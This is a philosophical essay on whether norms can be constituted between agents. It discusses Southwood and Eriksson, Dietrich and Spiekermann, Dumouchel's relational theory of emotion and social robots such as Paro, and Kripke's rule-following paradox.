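# Relational accounts of normativity: whether norms can be made between agents

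## What it means to say that norms exist between agents

Norms are standards by which conduct counts as correct or mistaken. People follow or break them when they queue, keep a promise, use a word or laugh at a funeral. Agents can also meet or violate reasons and obligations, and philosophers call this shared feature *normativity*. Many theories place norms in individuals, for example in what people approve of, expect or feel. On other theories, some norms are reasons that hold regardless of anyone's attitudes. On a *relational account*, a norm exists between agents, in virtue of how they answer and correct one another. Versions of this idea appear in the philosophy of law and of language, in research on joint action, and in theories of emotion such as that of the philosopher Paul Dumouchel.

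### A habit and a rule

Two colleagues, Ruth and Daniel, work on the same project in different buildings. Nobody has told them how quickly to answer messages, and they have never discussed it, but over a few months each comes to answer the other by evening. One evening Daniel does not answer.

An observer with a log of their messages could treat that evening as an exception to a pattern. The log supported a prediction that failed, and Ruth is surprised, just as she would be if Daniel, who always wears brown shoes, came to work in black ones. But Ruth may also ask Daniel for an explanation, and Daniel may apologise, and neither response would make sense for the shoes. If these responses are apt, the two of them have a norm and Daniel has broken it. Otherwise, they have only a regularity.

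In *Norms and Conventions*, Southwood and Eriksson (2011) distinguish three senses of "norm". The first is statistical, as when two cars are "the norm" for an Australian household. The second is a principle that is valid whether or not anyone accepts it. The third is a rule that some group does accept, such as the French rule of calling strangers *vous*. The statistical sense has no bearing on relational accounts, since a household with one car has not failed at anything.

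Southwood and Eriksson take their account of accepted rules from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Chess players not only move the queen in similar ways but also criticise a player who moves it wrongly, and they accept such criticism as legitimate when they make the wrong move themselves. Southwood and Eriksson then use two invented cases to distinguish habits from rules. In one, friends meet for lunch every Friday at Imelda's Inn, each coming because the others come. They all loathe obligations and would stop enjoying the lunches if anyone thought attendance was a duty, so there is no norm behind their regular meetings. In the other, Moldovans disapprove of urinating in public swimming pools and know that their compatriots disapprove too, but many do it anyway without being found out, so the norm exists even though behaviour does not match it. We therefore cannot tell from Ruth and Daniel's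 log, however long it grows, whether Daniel owed Ruth an answer.

The length of a habit does influence people's judgment, though. Bonalumi, Isella and Michael, in *Cueing implicit commitment*, gave online participants a story close to this one. You and Pam have spent every coffee break together on the office balcony, without ever agreeing to, and one day Pam does not turn up. The 196 participants rated the statement that Pam "owes you an explanation" on a scale from 0 to 5. The average was 3.13 among those told that the habit had lasted three years, and 2.10 among those told three days. A second story showed the same pattern with lower ratings (2.29 against 1.39). In a separate experiment, the effort of the person left waiting also mattered. Participants agreed more that Pam owed an apology when they imagined climbing five flights of stairs to meet her (2.38) than when they imagined that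 their office was round the corner (1.87).

Bonalumi and colleagues conclude that people judge such commitments to be stronger or weaker depending on cues about what the other person expects. But the averages lie near the middle of the scale, which could also mean that participants were unsure whether any obligation existed. The results also fit more than one theory of what the obligation is. A long habit may create the obligation, or it may only be evidence that Pam's partner has an expectation, which creates the obligation.

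### Causing, teaching and constituting

If Ruth and Daniel have a norm, it arose from their exchanges. Almost any theorist can accept this, so a relational account has to include a stronger claim.

Interaction *causes* a norm if, for example, months of messages lead two colleagues, Ruth and Daniel, each to believe that the other is entitled to a reply by evening, and the norm consists in those beliefs. It *teaches* a norm if the norm already existed, as when their firm has long required replies by evening and Daniel, who is new, learns this from Ruth's irritation. It *constitutes* a norm if the norm exists in the exchange itself, so that a full description of what Ruth and Daniel each think and feel would still leave the norm out. Only the claim that interaction constitutes norms separates relational accounts from their rivals. In *Norms in Social Interaction*, Lo Presti (2015) similarly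 separates the question of how people learn and act on norms from the analysis of what a norm is.

A parallel dispute about social cognition, the capacity to understand other people, shows how hard it is to tell whether interaction constitutes something or only enables it. De Jaegher, Di Paolo and Gallagher (2010), in *Can social interaction constitute social cognition?*, distinguish contextual, enabling and constitutive roles that interaction can play, and argue that social cognition does not reduce to mechanisms inside individuals. Herschbach, in *On the role of social interaction in social cognition*, objects that their taxonomy does not clearly separate these roles. The same worry applies to norms. Ruth and Daniel's norm would never have arisen without the office network, but the network is not part of the norm. Similarly, if a norm disappears when interaction stops, interaction may only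 have enabled it.

A thought experiment can test whether norms require interaction better than a correlation can, because it can remove the interaction and hold everything else fixed. In *What are social norms?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2026) describe a group whose members all independently dream that the others expect a certain kind of conduct. On waking, they believe the dream, form the same expectation themselves and start to behave accordingly. They now have the attitudes and behaviour that many theorists treat as sufficient for a social norm, but they have not communicated with each other. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that the group has only the illusion of a norm, and that a real one can arise later, once the members have communicated their support.

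The case is less decisive than it looks, because some who locate norms in attitudes can agree that the dreamers lack a norm. They require members to *know* what the others think, and a dream that happens to match the facts does not give knowledge. Ruth and Daniel would usually need to interact to get that knowledge, but interaction would then again be only a cause of the norm.

### Where a norm could be located

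Suppose that Daniel did something wrong that evening. A theorist can look in three places for what made it wrong.

One option is an *inner-state account*, which locates the norm in the colleagues' own states of mind. Each has a *normative attitude*, meaning that each regards a reply by evening as required, and perhaps each knows that the other does too. Such an account is still about individuals, however many people it mentions. Dietrich and Spiekermann illustrate this with a group in which Ann, Bob and Claire each expect everyone to wear blue shirts. That a majority expects blue shirts is a fact about the group only in the thin sense that it adds up facts about Ann, Bob and Claire.

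Another place to locate norms is in the exchange between agents, as Dietrich and Spiekermann propose. On their baseline account, a social norm requiring some conduct exists if, and because, enough members of a group have communicated to enough members that they want the conduct to be obligatory. Communication requires an expression, which can be a sentence, a nod or a reproach, and someone who perceives it. The members need not mean what they express. Dietrich and Spiekermann compare this to contracts, which bind even people who signed with private reservations.

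This relational account is fairly undemanding. It does not require anyone to adjust to anyone else, since some members could express the wish while others merely took it in. Other relational accounts require *reciprocal responsiveness*, a pattern in which each agent adjusts to the other's conduct and each adjustment depends on the other's. Ruth answers sooner because Daniel has begun to, he notices and keeps it up, and her reproach on the bad evening is part of the same pattern.

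Or the wrong could lie in a principle that holds whatever the two of them think or do, perhaps that nobody should keep another person waiting without good reason. Their history then matters only as a fact to which the principle applies, as a patient's weight matters to the right dose of a drug. Some philosophers hold this kind of view about belief. Lo Presti reports that they think a belief is correct only if it is true, and that a community could not change this by deciding otherwise.

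### Kinds of standard

An account may work for one kind of standard and break down for another, so it helps to know which kind is under discussion.

A *convention*, as the philosopher David Lewis defined it, is a regularity in behavior that solves a coordination problem. Almost everyone follows it and expects the others to do so. Almost everyone also prefers that one more person follow it if the others do, and would have preferred the same for some alternative if the others had followed that instead. All this is common knowledge. Ruth and Daniel would have a convention if both simply wanted to check messages at the same time of day, and early morning would have done as well as evening.

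Lewis thought that every convention is also a norm, because people think badly of anyone who departs from it. Southwood and Eriksson's counterexample is a group of friends who have lunch at Imelda's Inn. Verbeek (2010), in *Conventions, Norms and Law*, is closer to Lewis. He holds that the interdependent expectations in a convention already give people reasons to act, and that social norms are conventions backed by emotional dispositions such as resentment and indignation. The friends do have reasons to turn up, since each wants to see the others. But that doesn't settle whether staying away would be wrong, and Southwood and Eriksson argue more convincingly that it would not be.

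*Social norms* are informal requirements of a particular group, and on Southwood and Eriksson's view they depend partly on custom. For example, Oxford dons think that one must pass the port to the left partly because they believe that dons do so. *Moral norms* don't depend on custom in this way. Canadians think it is wrong to murder one's parents, but not because few Canadians do it.

The standards by which an *emotion* is *fitting* are different again. Fear fits what is dangerous, and anger fits a wrong. If Ruth is angry with Daniel but her message never reached him, her anger did not fit, even if both of them had treated it as justified. It is easy to believe that two people can make a convention about messages, and they can certainly change what there is between them to be angry about. It is much harder to believe that they could make fear the fitting response to something harmless.

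### What a norm requires and what makes it a norm

If Daniel has a duty, he owes it to Ruth. Philosophers call a duty owed to someone a *directed obligation*. Breaching it would wrong that person, who may demand its performance. The content of such a duty is relational, since nobody can state it in full without mentioning the person to whom it is owed, but its ground may not be relational.

Whether a norm makes people owe things to one another can vary independently of what grounds the norm. A passer-by who sees a stranger drowning plausibly owes the stranger a rescue, even if they have never interacted. An office can also come to require ties through months of remarks and disapproving looks, and a man who doesn't wear one may wrong nobody in particular. Dietrich and Spiekermann draw a related distinction between a norm *for* a group and a norm *by* a group. A moral duty of the rich to relieve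 poverty is a norm for the rich that the rich did not make. A relational account is a claim about what grounds norms, so the mere fact that people owe things to one another is no evidence for it.

### Error, circularity, authority and reach

Four tests bring out where an account of norms is strong and where it is weak.

One question for a relational account is whether one participant, or both together, can get the norm wrong. Southwood and Eriksson argue that people must be able to fail to live up to a demand, and that this may be true of whole groups. Lo Presti holds that a social norm needs at least two people, because a standard that is only one person's opinion puts nobody in a position to correct anyone. With two people, Ruth can correct Daniel, but shared error is harder to explain. Suppose their exchanges had settled on six o'clock and both now believe that midnight was always fine.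 If the norm is whatever their current pattern displays, the norm has changed and they have made no mistake. Dietrich and Spiekermann can partly explain shared error, because on their account past communication can ground a present norm, much as a past promise does, and two people can misremember what they communicated. But they also hold that a norm loses support after a long silence, so if the mistake lasted long enough, the six o'clock norm would no longer exist.

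*Circularity.* The theorist may be unable to describe the interaction without already relying on norms. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's account, people communicate that they want something to be *obligatory*. This is not a problem if the aim is to explain social norms, since obligation is a wider notion. But it doesn't help explain how there come to be any norms at all, because Ruth and Daniel would need to grasp obligation before they could make their first norm. Communication may also involve norms in another way, since many philosophers hold that a sound or mark has meaning only if people can use it correctly or incorrectly. Their opponents reply, as Lo Presti explains, that "correct" may be purely descriptive here, like "true".

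On the baseline account, a social norm can exist without having authority over the people it applies to. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a mafia boss who orders every front door painted blue. If the frightened neighbours feign approval well enough, a social norm exists. Fear gives them a prudential reason to obey it, but not the kind of reason that makes disobedience wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann suggest three things that could supply that kind of reason: the group exercised its collective autonomy in making the norm, its members justified the norm to one another with reasons that all could accept, or everyone consented. They allow that the resulting reason may be a moral one, on the pattern "if a group has settled on a rule in such a way, follow it". A critic of relational accounts can point out that this principle did not come from any exchange between the neighbours.

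A relational account must explain a norm's reach, meaning whom it binds beyond the people who made it. If Leila takes over Daniel's job and norms bind only by consent, she owes Ruth no reply by evening until she agrees to one. Dietrich and Spiekermann object to the consent view because it lets newcomers and outsiders escape norms in this way. They also see a danger in extending norms too far. If people in Britain settled among themselves how people in Vietnam should use cutlery, the result could be a social norm, but an "imperial" one with no authority over the Vietnamese. Moral norms are the hardest case. A ban on cruelty binds people who have never exchanged a word with its victims, so a relational account of morality needs either some wider exchange that includes them all or a reason that does not depend on exchange.

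## Dumouchel's theory of emotion as coordination

Dietrich and Spiekermann's account of social norms starts with people who already want some conduct to be obligatory. The Canadian philosopher Paul Dumouchel starts at an earlier stage, with people who do not yet know whether they like each other. He presents his theory as one of emotion, not of norms, but it matters for relational accounts because it describes how agents can settle something between them without an agreement, a rule or any grasp of obligation. If norms could develop from such a process, a relational account could avoid circularity.

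Damiano and Dumouchel (2020), in *Emotions in Relation*, reject the view that emotions are properties of individuals, whether people or machines. On that view, an emotion is a property in two senses: some beings have emotions and others lack them, and each emotion belongs to the one who has it. My anger, for example, would take place in my mind or body even when it shows on my face. People who ask whether machines can have emotions usually take this view for granted.

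### From undecided interests to emotions

Suppose that Ruth and Daniel's firm lets them choose between one joint project and two separate ones, with the same pay and hours. The pay and hours give Daniel no reason to prefer either option. He would enjoy working with Ruth if she were willing and hate it if she were reluctant, and Ruth feels the same about working with him. Damiano and Dumouchel think that people are in this position most of the time. Human advantages depend mainly on dealings with other humans, so material circumstances *under-determine* people's interests, meaning that they leave open what people want. People's preferences therefore depend on one another's.

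Lewis's definition of a convention assumes that people already have preferences. Damiano and Dumouchel object to game-theoretic models of coordination on similar grounds. They say these models assume that agents with partly shared interests will collaborate, and leave out the question "who do you want to play with?" This objection is too broad, since biologists do model animals that choose their partners. But those models usually start from each partner's value, and Damiano and Dumouchel want to explain how a partner comes to be worth having.

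Damiano and Dumouchel's premise is stronger for some interests than for others. A hungry man wants bread whatever the baker thinks of him, but whether he wants to share an office with someone is much more likely to depend on how they get on. Damiano and Dumouchel assert the premise for our species in general and offer no evidence of how far it holds. A narrower version, limited to interests such as friendship and shared work, would be enough for the rest of their argument.

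Attitudes partly determine one another. Ruth's attitude to Daniel partly determines his attitude to her, which partly determines hers to him. Damiano and Dumouchel use the term *affective coordination* for the process in which agents jointly determine what they intend to do and what they intend towards each other. Coordination in this sense need not be friendly. Two enemies have coordinated, and so have two people who ignore each other.

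This coordination happens through expression. When Ruth comes in, Daniel may or may not look up, and his voice may be warm or flat. He is mostly unaware of how his gestures, posture and tone affect her. She attends more to his expression than to her own, but she is also unaware of much of what she picks up.

On this account, emotions are the moments that stand out in the process. Ruth and Daniel may reach a *fixed point*, a state that keeps reproducing itself, such as steady mutual liking. Their attitudes may suddenly reverse, or they may go on for a long time without being able to tell what the other intends. Damiano and Dumouchel hold that any such moment is an emotion because of a feature of the coordination between at least two agents, rather than the mental or bodily state of one of them. Dumouchel put this more bluntly in *Conversation with Paul Dumouchel* (2025), telling Huby and Ervas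 that emotions as people commonly define them do not exist. He said there is only a continuous flow of affective dispositions, parts of which we label "anger" or "sadness".

Damiano and Dumouchel argue that expression comes before emotion, because coordination rests on expression and emotions are moments of coordination. On their account, Ruth's frown and Daniel's response to it come first, and the anger emerges from their exchange, whereas most people would say that Ruth frowns because she is angry. The argument works only if "expression" means movements and tones that affect other people, whatever lies behind them, rather than outward signs of emotion. An opponent can accept this definition and still ask why Ruth frowned. If some state of hers explains the frown, and that state is what most people mean by "anger", then Damiano and Dumouchel have applied the word to something else, and the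 state it usually names still comes before the expression.

They would not be troubled by the charge of changing the subject, since they accept that their definition excludes some things people call emotions and includes others that have no name. They think everyday ideas about emotion are no better a guide than everyday ideas about physics, and they count the conflict with common sense in the theory's favour. This defence makes the theory hard to refute. They can say that a hiker's fright at a noise in an empty forest is not an emotion in their sense, or that it belongs to a longer history of coordination with other people. Physicists were justified in overruling common sense because their theories made better predictions, and the article reports no comparable success for the new definition.

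### Being sad and being taller

Damiano and Dumouchel explain how emotion is relational by comparing being sad to being taller than someone. Being taller than Louise is a property of John, but he could not have it if Louise did not exist. Sadness is also a property of an individual, but nobody could have it independently of others. They add that other people need not be the cause or the target of the sadness. A man's sadness about losing his job, for example, can still be a moment in his relations with other people.

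Damiano and Dumouchel's comparison with relative height is too weak to support a relational account of emotion. John and Louise each have a height, and these two facts about individuals determine who is taller. If emotions were relational only in this way, a list of everyone's inner states would still determine who was angry with whom, and a defender of inner states could accept the theory without giving anything up. Distance would have been a better comparison, because we can't work out whether John and Louise are standing a metre apart from separate descriptions of each of them alone. Damiano and Dumouchel have to show that emotions are more like distance than like relative height.

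### Sincerity without an inner test

Daniel tells Ruth that he is glad to be working with her. Normally, we would call him sincere if he really feels glad. Damiano and Dumouchel cannot use this test, because on their theory gladness is not essentially an inner event that his words could match. They adopt the slogan "sincerity is consistency", which goes back to Ross and Dumouchel's *Sincerity is Just Consistency* (2004). (In a companion paper, *Emotions as Strategic Signals*, the two rework an economist's theory of emotions as commitment devices.)

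Damiano and Dumouchel explain the slogan with a term from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A *projectible* predicate is one that we may extend from past cases to new ones. For example, we rightly expect the next emerald to be green because every emerald examined so far has been green. Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain future date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is also grue, but nobody should expect emeralds dug up after that date to be blue. Daniel is sincere, then, if "glad to work with Ruth" is like "green" and describes a pattern in their relations that continues. For instance, he keeps volunteering for joint tasks, and his manner doesn't change once she has agreed to do the dull part.

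But a nephew might despise his rich aunt and still be kind to her every day until she dies. By the test of consistency, he would be sincere. A defender could say that his contempt would show, since people control so little of their own expression. That may be true, but it would only make consistency good evidence of sincerity, whereas Damiano and Dumouchel claim that sincerity is consistency.

Herman Melville's story *Benito Cereno*, which Dumouchel analyses in his 1995 book *Émotions*, suggests a better reply. The legal philosopher Paolo Heritier retells Dumouchel's reading in the introduction to *Le grand entretien avec Paul Dumouchel*, an interview by Gilbert, Heritier and Vignon (2022). An American captain, Delano, offers help to a Spanish slave ship whose captain, Cereno, seems to be in command. In fact the enslaved people on board have mutinied and are holding Cereno hostage. They force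 him to act as captain, while he tries to hint at the truth without alerting them. Delano passes through fear, hope and relief so quickly that none of them takes shape, and he is left with an unease he cannot name or explain. The main fact he cannot see is about a relation, the one between Cereno and the mutineers. In the same way, the nephew's insincerity could consist in a clash between how he treats his aunt and how he talks about her to his friends. This reply covers most real hypocrites, but not a nephew who hides his contempt from everyone. If such a person is possible, sincerity is more than consistency.

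Damiano and Dumouchel also claim that nobody can intend the process of affective coordination. On their account, Daniel's intention towards Ruth results from the process. If taking part required an intention towards her, that intention would have to come from an earlier round of coordination, which would require another intention, and so on without end. This regress shows only that some coordination must happen without being intended. Daniel can still decide to smile at Ruth to win her over, and his decision can rest on attitudes that formed earlier without his noticing. The regress argument therefore does not establish Damiano and Dumouchel's stronger claim that the process is neither something people are conscious of nor something they want to do.

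### A case of friendship, hostility and alternation

In the conversation with Huby and Ervas, Dumouchel says that whether he likes a woman depends partly on whether she likes him, especially at the beginning. If her liking depends on his in the same way, the matter is "undecidable". Such exchanges produce what he calls a "settlement" of dispositions, which is not always the same.

Suppose that two agents, A and B, are each friendly if and only if the other is friendly at the same moment. They could both be friendly or both be hostile, and the condition doesn't determine which. Now suppose that each reacts with a delay, so that each is friendly at one meeting if and only if the other was friendly at the previous one. Their conduct at the first meeting then determines their conduct at every later meeting.

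| First meeting | Second meeting | Third meeting | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both friendly | Both friendly | Both friendly | Lasting friendship |
| Both hostile | Both hostile | Both hostile | Lasting hostility |
| A friendly, B hostile | A hostile, B friendly | A friendly, B hostile | Endless alternation |

A and B have the same dispositions in every row, so someone who knew those dispositions perfectly still could not tell whether the two were friends. This supports Dumouchel's view that character alone does not decide how people get on. It also suggests that emotions are more like distance, which is a relation between things, than like height, which is a property of one thing.

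However, the dispositions *together with* the first moves do fix the outcome, and an inner-state theorist can use this. A remembers what B last did, and B remembers what A last did. Each memory is a state of one individual, and the two memories and the dispositions determine every later meeting. So the outcome can depend on a shared history without proving that anything exists beyond the two agents and what each remembers from the last meeting.

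Nothing in the model counts as a mistake either. Suppose A and B have been friendly for nine meetings, and at the tenth A is hostile because of a toothache. At the eleventh meeting B is hostile and A is friendly, and they alternate from then on. B cannot excuse A, and A cannot apologise, because each can only copy the other. If one of them later happens to be friendly when due to be hostile, they are friends again. Both events are departures from a disposition, and nothing in the model makes the first a wrong or the second a kindness.

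The model is also simpler than Dumouchel's theory. He thinks that attitudes only partly determine each other, and that one person may go on liking another who doesn't like him. In the model, A and B cannot settle into one-sided liking, because each responds only to the other's last move.

### Girard and the origin of separate agents

Much of this way of thinking comes from René Girard, the French theorist of culture and violence, whose work Dumouchel read early in his career. Girard's *mimetic theory* holds that people largely acquire their desires by imitating other people's, which makes them rivals for the same things and leads to violence. Dumouchel and Jean-Pierre Dupuy applied the theory to economics in a 1979 book. Dumouchel compares mimetic theory to the theory of gravitation. A builder must account for gravity in every part of a house, but gravity does not explain the whole house.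 Similarly, he holds that how much imitation explains in a given case is an empirical question.

Dumouchel most values Girard's habit of restating problems. His example is sacrifice, which scholars had usually treated as a gift to the gods. Girard treated it as the outcome of a spontaneous process, not understood by its participants, in which a community's violence converges on a single victim. Affective coordination has the same form, because its order arises from many small responses without anyone intending it. But Dumouchel insists that affective coordination can end in asymmetry, so it is not simply imitation, which would leave agents feeling alike.

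In *Émotions*, Dumouchel also took up a more radical idea from Girard. As Dumouchel reads him, Girard starts with a continuum and asks how individuals become separate within it, whereas most social theorists start with separate individuals and ask how they combine. In a passage that Heritier quotes when introducing the interview by Gilbert and colleagues, Dumouchel writes that affective life links independent agents and is also the means by which they *become* independent. The two claims are hard to reconcile, since a process can link agents only if there are already at least two of them. The most charitable reading is that infants take part in exchanges before they can tell themselves apart from their partners, and learn the difference in those exchanges.

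In the French interview, Dumouchel calls being the object of another's attention *le rapport premier*, the primary relation. The other may be looking at me, carrying me, making me laugh or changing my nappy, and each of these reveals that the other is a different kind of thing from a stone that falls on me. "The primacy of interaction" would be a convenient label for this side of his thought, but *le rapport premier* is the nearest he comes to that phrase in the 2020 article and the two interviews.

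### Paro and the need for a third thing

Dumouchel denies that two partners absorbed in each other have an ideal relationship, which would follow if interaction were all that mattered. His main example is the robot Paro, a mechanical baby seal designed by the Japanese roboticist Takanori Shibata. Care homes and hospitals use it in place of therapy animals. Paro responds to people who hold it and to nothing else.

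A dog will watch a passing fly or fetch a stick, so its relationship with its owner includes other objects. Paro has no such world of objects, and Dumouchel calls the resulting relation one of *pure sociality*, in which the partners have only each other. He told Huby and Ervas that Paro comes close to being a "glorified teddy bear".

Dumouchel (2017) writes in *Of Objects and Affect* that pure sociality is rare among humans, since most social relations rest on some object or pretext. Violence and passionate love are among the few exceptions, and he suggests that they can defeat themselves. A man obsessed with his enemy forgets what they were fighting about. This worry connects with Girard, because rivals who imitate each other too intensely become fixed on each other and lose sight of the world. Dumouchel's remedy for robots is to give them an objective that they can pursue with a person.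 He makes a similar point about infancy in the French interview. A child and an adult begin in a fused relation, and when one gets the other to attend to an object, the relation gains a third term, which helps the two become distinct.

This is a serious qualification. The exchange comes first for Dumouchel, but a good relation needs something that the exchange did not make.

### Whether robots can be emotional agents without emotions

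Dumouchel came to *social robots*, machines built to act as social partners for people, through his work on emotion. When he and Damiano toured Japanese laboratories, he thought the psychological theories the engineers relied on were flawed and did not fit what they were building. In 2020 the two argued that some of these machines can become "emotional agents". Such a robot and its user adjust their expressions to each other, which changes what each is disposed to do. In a 2025 conversation, however, Huby and Ervas remarked that robots cannot experience emotions or feelings, and Dumouchel agreed that robots don't have emotions. He also said that robots can simulate empathy without experiencing it and that they don't get angry.

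The two claims are consistent if "have" has its ordinary meaning. Damiano and Dumouchel wrote in 2020 that machines probably cannot have emotions in the sense of private inner events. They claimed instead that robots can take part in a process between agents. Moutat (2018) likewise reports that they reject the choice between building robots with "true" emotions and building robots that only pretend to have them.

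Dumouchel's denial that robots have emotions is harder to reconcile with his own definition of emotion. If John is taller than Louise, then Louise is shorter than John, so a relational property of one implies a relational property of the other. If a user's delight is a moment in her coordination with a robot, we should expect the robot to have some emotional property too. Either robots do have emotions in the relational sense, and Dumouchel denies only that they have them in the ordinary sense, which he rejects, or taking part in the coordination is not enough to have an emotion.

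His other remarks suggest that an emotional agent must also have interests of its own. He told Gilbert and colleagues that nobody knows how to build a machine that has them, and that robots attend only to what we tell them to. Robots also fall outside Girard's theory, which is about reciprocal imitation. Damiano and Dumouchel's argument about humans began with agents whose interests were undecided and who settled their intentions towards each other. For robots, they speak instead of "dispositions to action", which a machine can have without caring how anything turns out. They also say that interaction changes the robot's dispositions only in some cases. So the claim that a robot can be an emotional agent holds, at best, for machines whose dispositions change through interaction, and only in a weaker sense than the one the theory began with.

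### From emotions to norms

Damiano and Dumouchel's article contains no theory of norms. The only rules they discuss are ethical guidelines for robots, which they would rather discover as new situations require them than derive from principles fixed in advance. Any account of how affective coordination leads to norms is therefore a reconstruction.

The most natural reconstruction has three steps. Ruth and Daniel's exchanges settle into a pattern of warmth and prompt replies. Each comes to rely on the pattern and reacts when the other departs from it. Those reactions turn the pattern into a standard, so that a cold or late reply is now a breach. Dumouchel's theory provides the first step and perhaps part of the second. The third is the difficult one, and it is not in the texts. Ruth's irritation at a late reply may just be part of the coordination, pushing Daniel back towards promptness. In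 that case they have a stable pattern, like the friends in the model, but departing from it is not a mistake. Or her irritation may present Daniel as having done something wrong, in which case the reconstruction uses the idea of a wrong without explaining it.

Dumouchel makes one direct remark about where normativity comes from. Talking to Gilbert and colleagues about Descartes, who imagined an evil demon that deceives him about everything, he says that a solitary doubter could not understand what being mistaken means unless someone else told him he was wrong. Children are in this position every day. They cannot know that they are doing something badly until another person tells them, and in telling them, "on crée la normativité en la leur imposant" (one creates normativity by imposing it on them), which he regards as a good thing.

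This is a relational claim about normativity, but it does not follow from affective coordination. An adult who corrects a child already has a standard, and the influence runs from adult to child, whereas affective coordination runs both ways. Such correction looks more like teaching a norm than constituting one. The claim about error is also too strong. A toddler who wants her tower of blocks to stand can find out that she has built it badly when it falls, though she may need other people to learn that it was rude to knock down her brother's.

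In *Benito Cereno*, Delano's duty to help did not arise between him and Cereno. He brought it with him, since he was following an old and universal rule that a captain must help sailors in distress. Heritier, in his part of the introduction to the French interview, suggests that nobody can state what the rule requires separately from the situations in which it applies, and that in this one it shows itself only through Delano's discomfort. This is a plausible account of how emotion helps people *apply* a norm they already have.

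The reconstruction is strongest on circularity. It starts from gestures, tones and the responses they provoke, none of which requires a grasp of obligation. (Dumouchel does mention social norms when he explains how people label their emotions, but the underlying process does not depend on the labels.) Because it starts from so little, the reconstruction explains little about error. Dumouchel's idea of a third thing could help here. If Ruth and Daniel are writing a budget together, both can be wrong about a figure, because neither their liking for each other nor their agreement changes the sum. This explains how they can share an error about the budget, but not yet how they can share one about what they owe each other.

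Authority is a greater problem. Affective coordination comes before both cooperation and conflict, so a bully and a victim who have settled into their roles have completed it as fully as two friends. Girard's crowd, united against one person, has also reached a settlement, but that gives nobody a reason to think the victim deserved to die. In the French interview, Dumouchel describes political authority as having force without needing to use it. This may explain why people obey, but not when they ought to.

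The reconstructed norm also applies only to the people who settled it. If Leila replaces Daniel, she and Ruth must start again, with new looks and tones of voice, and they may settle on a different norm. We expect that of friendship. But if the firm's clients depend on replies by evening, Leila can fail them on her first day, before she has settled anything with anyone.

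## Rule-following and mutual recognition

The reconstruction of Dumouchel's theory did not show how a stable pattern becomes a standard. A further difficulty is that the same behaviour fits more than one rule. Suppose Daniel has answered a hundred of Ruth's messages by evening. His record fits the rule "answer by evening", but it fits equally well the rule "answer the first hundred messages by evening, and later ones whenever you like". If Daniel ignores the next message, he breaks the first rule but not the second. Nobody would take the second rule seriously, but nothing in the hundred replies excludes it.

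Ludwig Wittgenstein raised the problem of rule-following in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), and Saul Kripke gave it its best-known form in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Robert Brandom responded with a relational account of both social rules and the meaning of words. On his account, norms come from people treating one another as answerable for what they say and do.

### Plus and quus

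Suppose that a woman has only ever added numbers below 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. Kripke imagines a sceptic who suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, *quus*:

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise.

Every sum she has ever done fits both functions. If she meant quus, and wants to go on using the word as before, she should answer 5.

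The sceptic grants her a perfect memory and access to every relevant fact about her mind and behaviour, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022). He then asks which of these facts makes it true that she meant plus. If even an ideal search finds none, there is no such fact. The same question arises for any word at any time, so it would follow that nobody ever means anything. Kripke calls this conclusion "insane and intolerable", but it is hard to find the mistake in the argument.

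The argument threatens norms as well as meanings. If nothing about Ruth and Daniel determines which rule they have been following, nothing determines whether his silence after a hundred replies is a breach.

### Looking for the rule inside the speaker

The woman could answer that she learned a general method. To add 68 and 57, she counts out heaps of 68 and 57 marbles, pushes them together and counts the result. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* explains, the sceptic can ask what she meant by "count". Perhaps she meant "quount", which is the same as counting except that the answer is 5 for any heap made by combining large ones. A further rule for using "count" would raise the same question, and so on without end. A mental picture of merging heaps doesn't help either, because she could apply the picture in more than one way.

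Simplicity seems to favour plus. David Lewis argued that quus is a less natural thing to mean, since it requires doing something different once the numbers get big. Critics reply that the woman just knows what she means, without looking for the simplest account of her past answers. They also doubt that one notion of naturalness could cover both physical properties and mathematical functions.

Other philosophers appeal to dispositions. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and the woman may likewise have been disposed to answer 125 before anyone asked. But some numbers are so large that she would die before taking them in. A function that matches plus for smaller numbers and gives 5 for these would also fit all her dispositions. Simon Blackburn replied that a glass is disposed to break near a distant star, even though nobody could get it there intact. Paul Boghossian answered that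 the glass would be the same glass there, whereas the woman would need a brain the size of the universe to take in the numbers. How she would answer with such a brain doesn't show how she is disposed to answer now.

A dispositional account of meaning also makes mistakes hard to explain. Smith always forgets to carry, so he answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. If his dispositions determine what he means by "plus", he is correctly computing some other function rather than adding badly.

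Another reply is that meaning addition by "plus" is a basic state of mind that can't be explained in other terms. Kripke thought this desperate, because it leaves unclear how a finite mind could contain the answers to infinitely many sums. John McDowell defends the idea better by denying that understanding a rule always involves interpreting it. Someone with the right training can simply add, which stops the regress of rules for applying rules. This leaves open whether the training, or the practice it leads to, has to involve other people.

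### Kripke's appeal to the community

Kripke thinks it does. In his solution, which he attributes to Wittgenstein, he concedes that no fact about the woman makes it true that she means plus. On this approach, philosophers should ask when people are justified in asserting "she means plus" instead of asking what makes it true. The conditions for justified assertion involve other people. Martin Kusch defends a communal view of this kind in *A Sceptical Guide to Meaning and Rules* (2006).

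Kripke's example is a customer who hands a grocer a slip marked "five red apples". The grocer counts to five, handing over an apple at each number. If he goes on using number words as the customer would, she is justified in asserting that he means five by "five". If his answers became bizarre, she would lose that justification and probably shop elsewhere. A Robinson Crusoe who had been alone since birth would have nobody to compare himself with, so whatever seemed right to him would be right, and there would be no real distinction between right and wrong.

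Blackburn objects that the same is true of a community, for which whatever seems right to everyone is right. A community's dispositions are also finite, so a whole community could be using quus or something like it. Suppose everybody in a country forgets to carry and agrees that 19 + 19 is 28. Kripke's defenders can point out that he only describes when people are justified in *calling* an answer wrong, and never claims that agreement *makes* an answer right. This avoids the absurd result that 28 would be the correct sum. But it leaves nothing that would make the whole country's answer a mistake, so the view explains how a group can correct one of its members but not how the group itself can be wrong.

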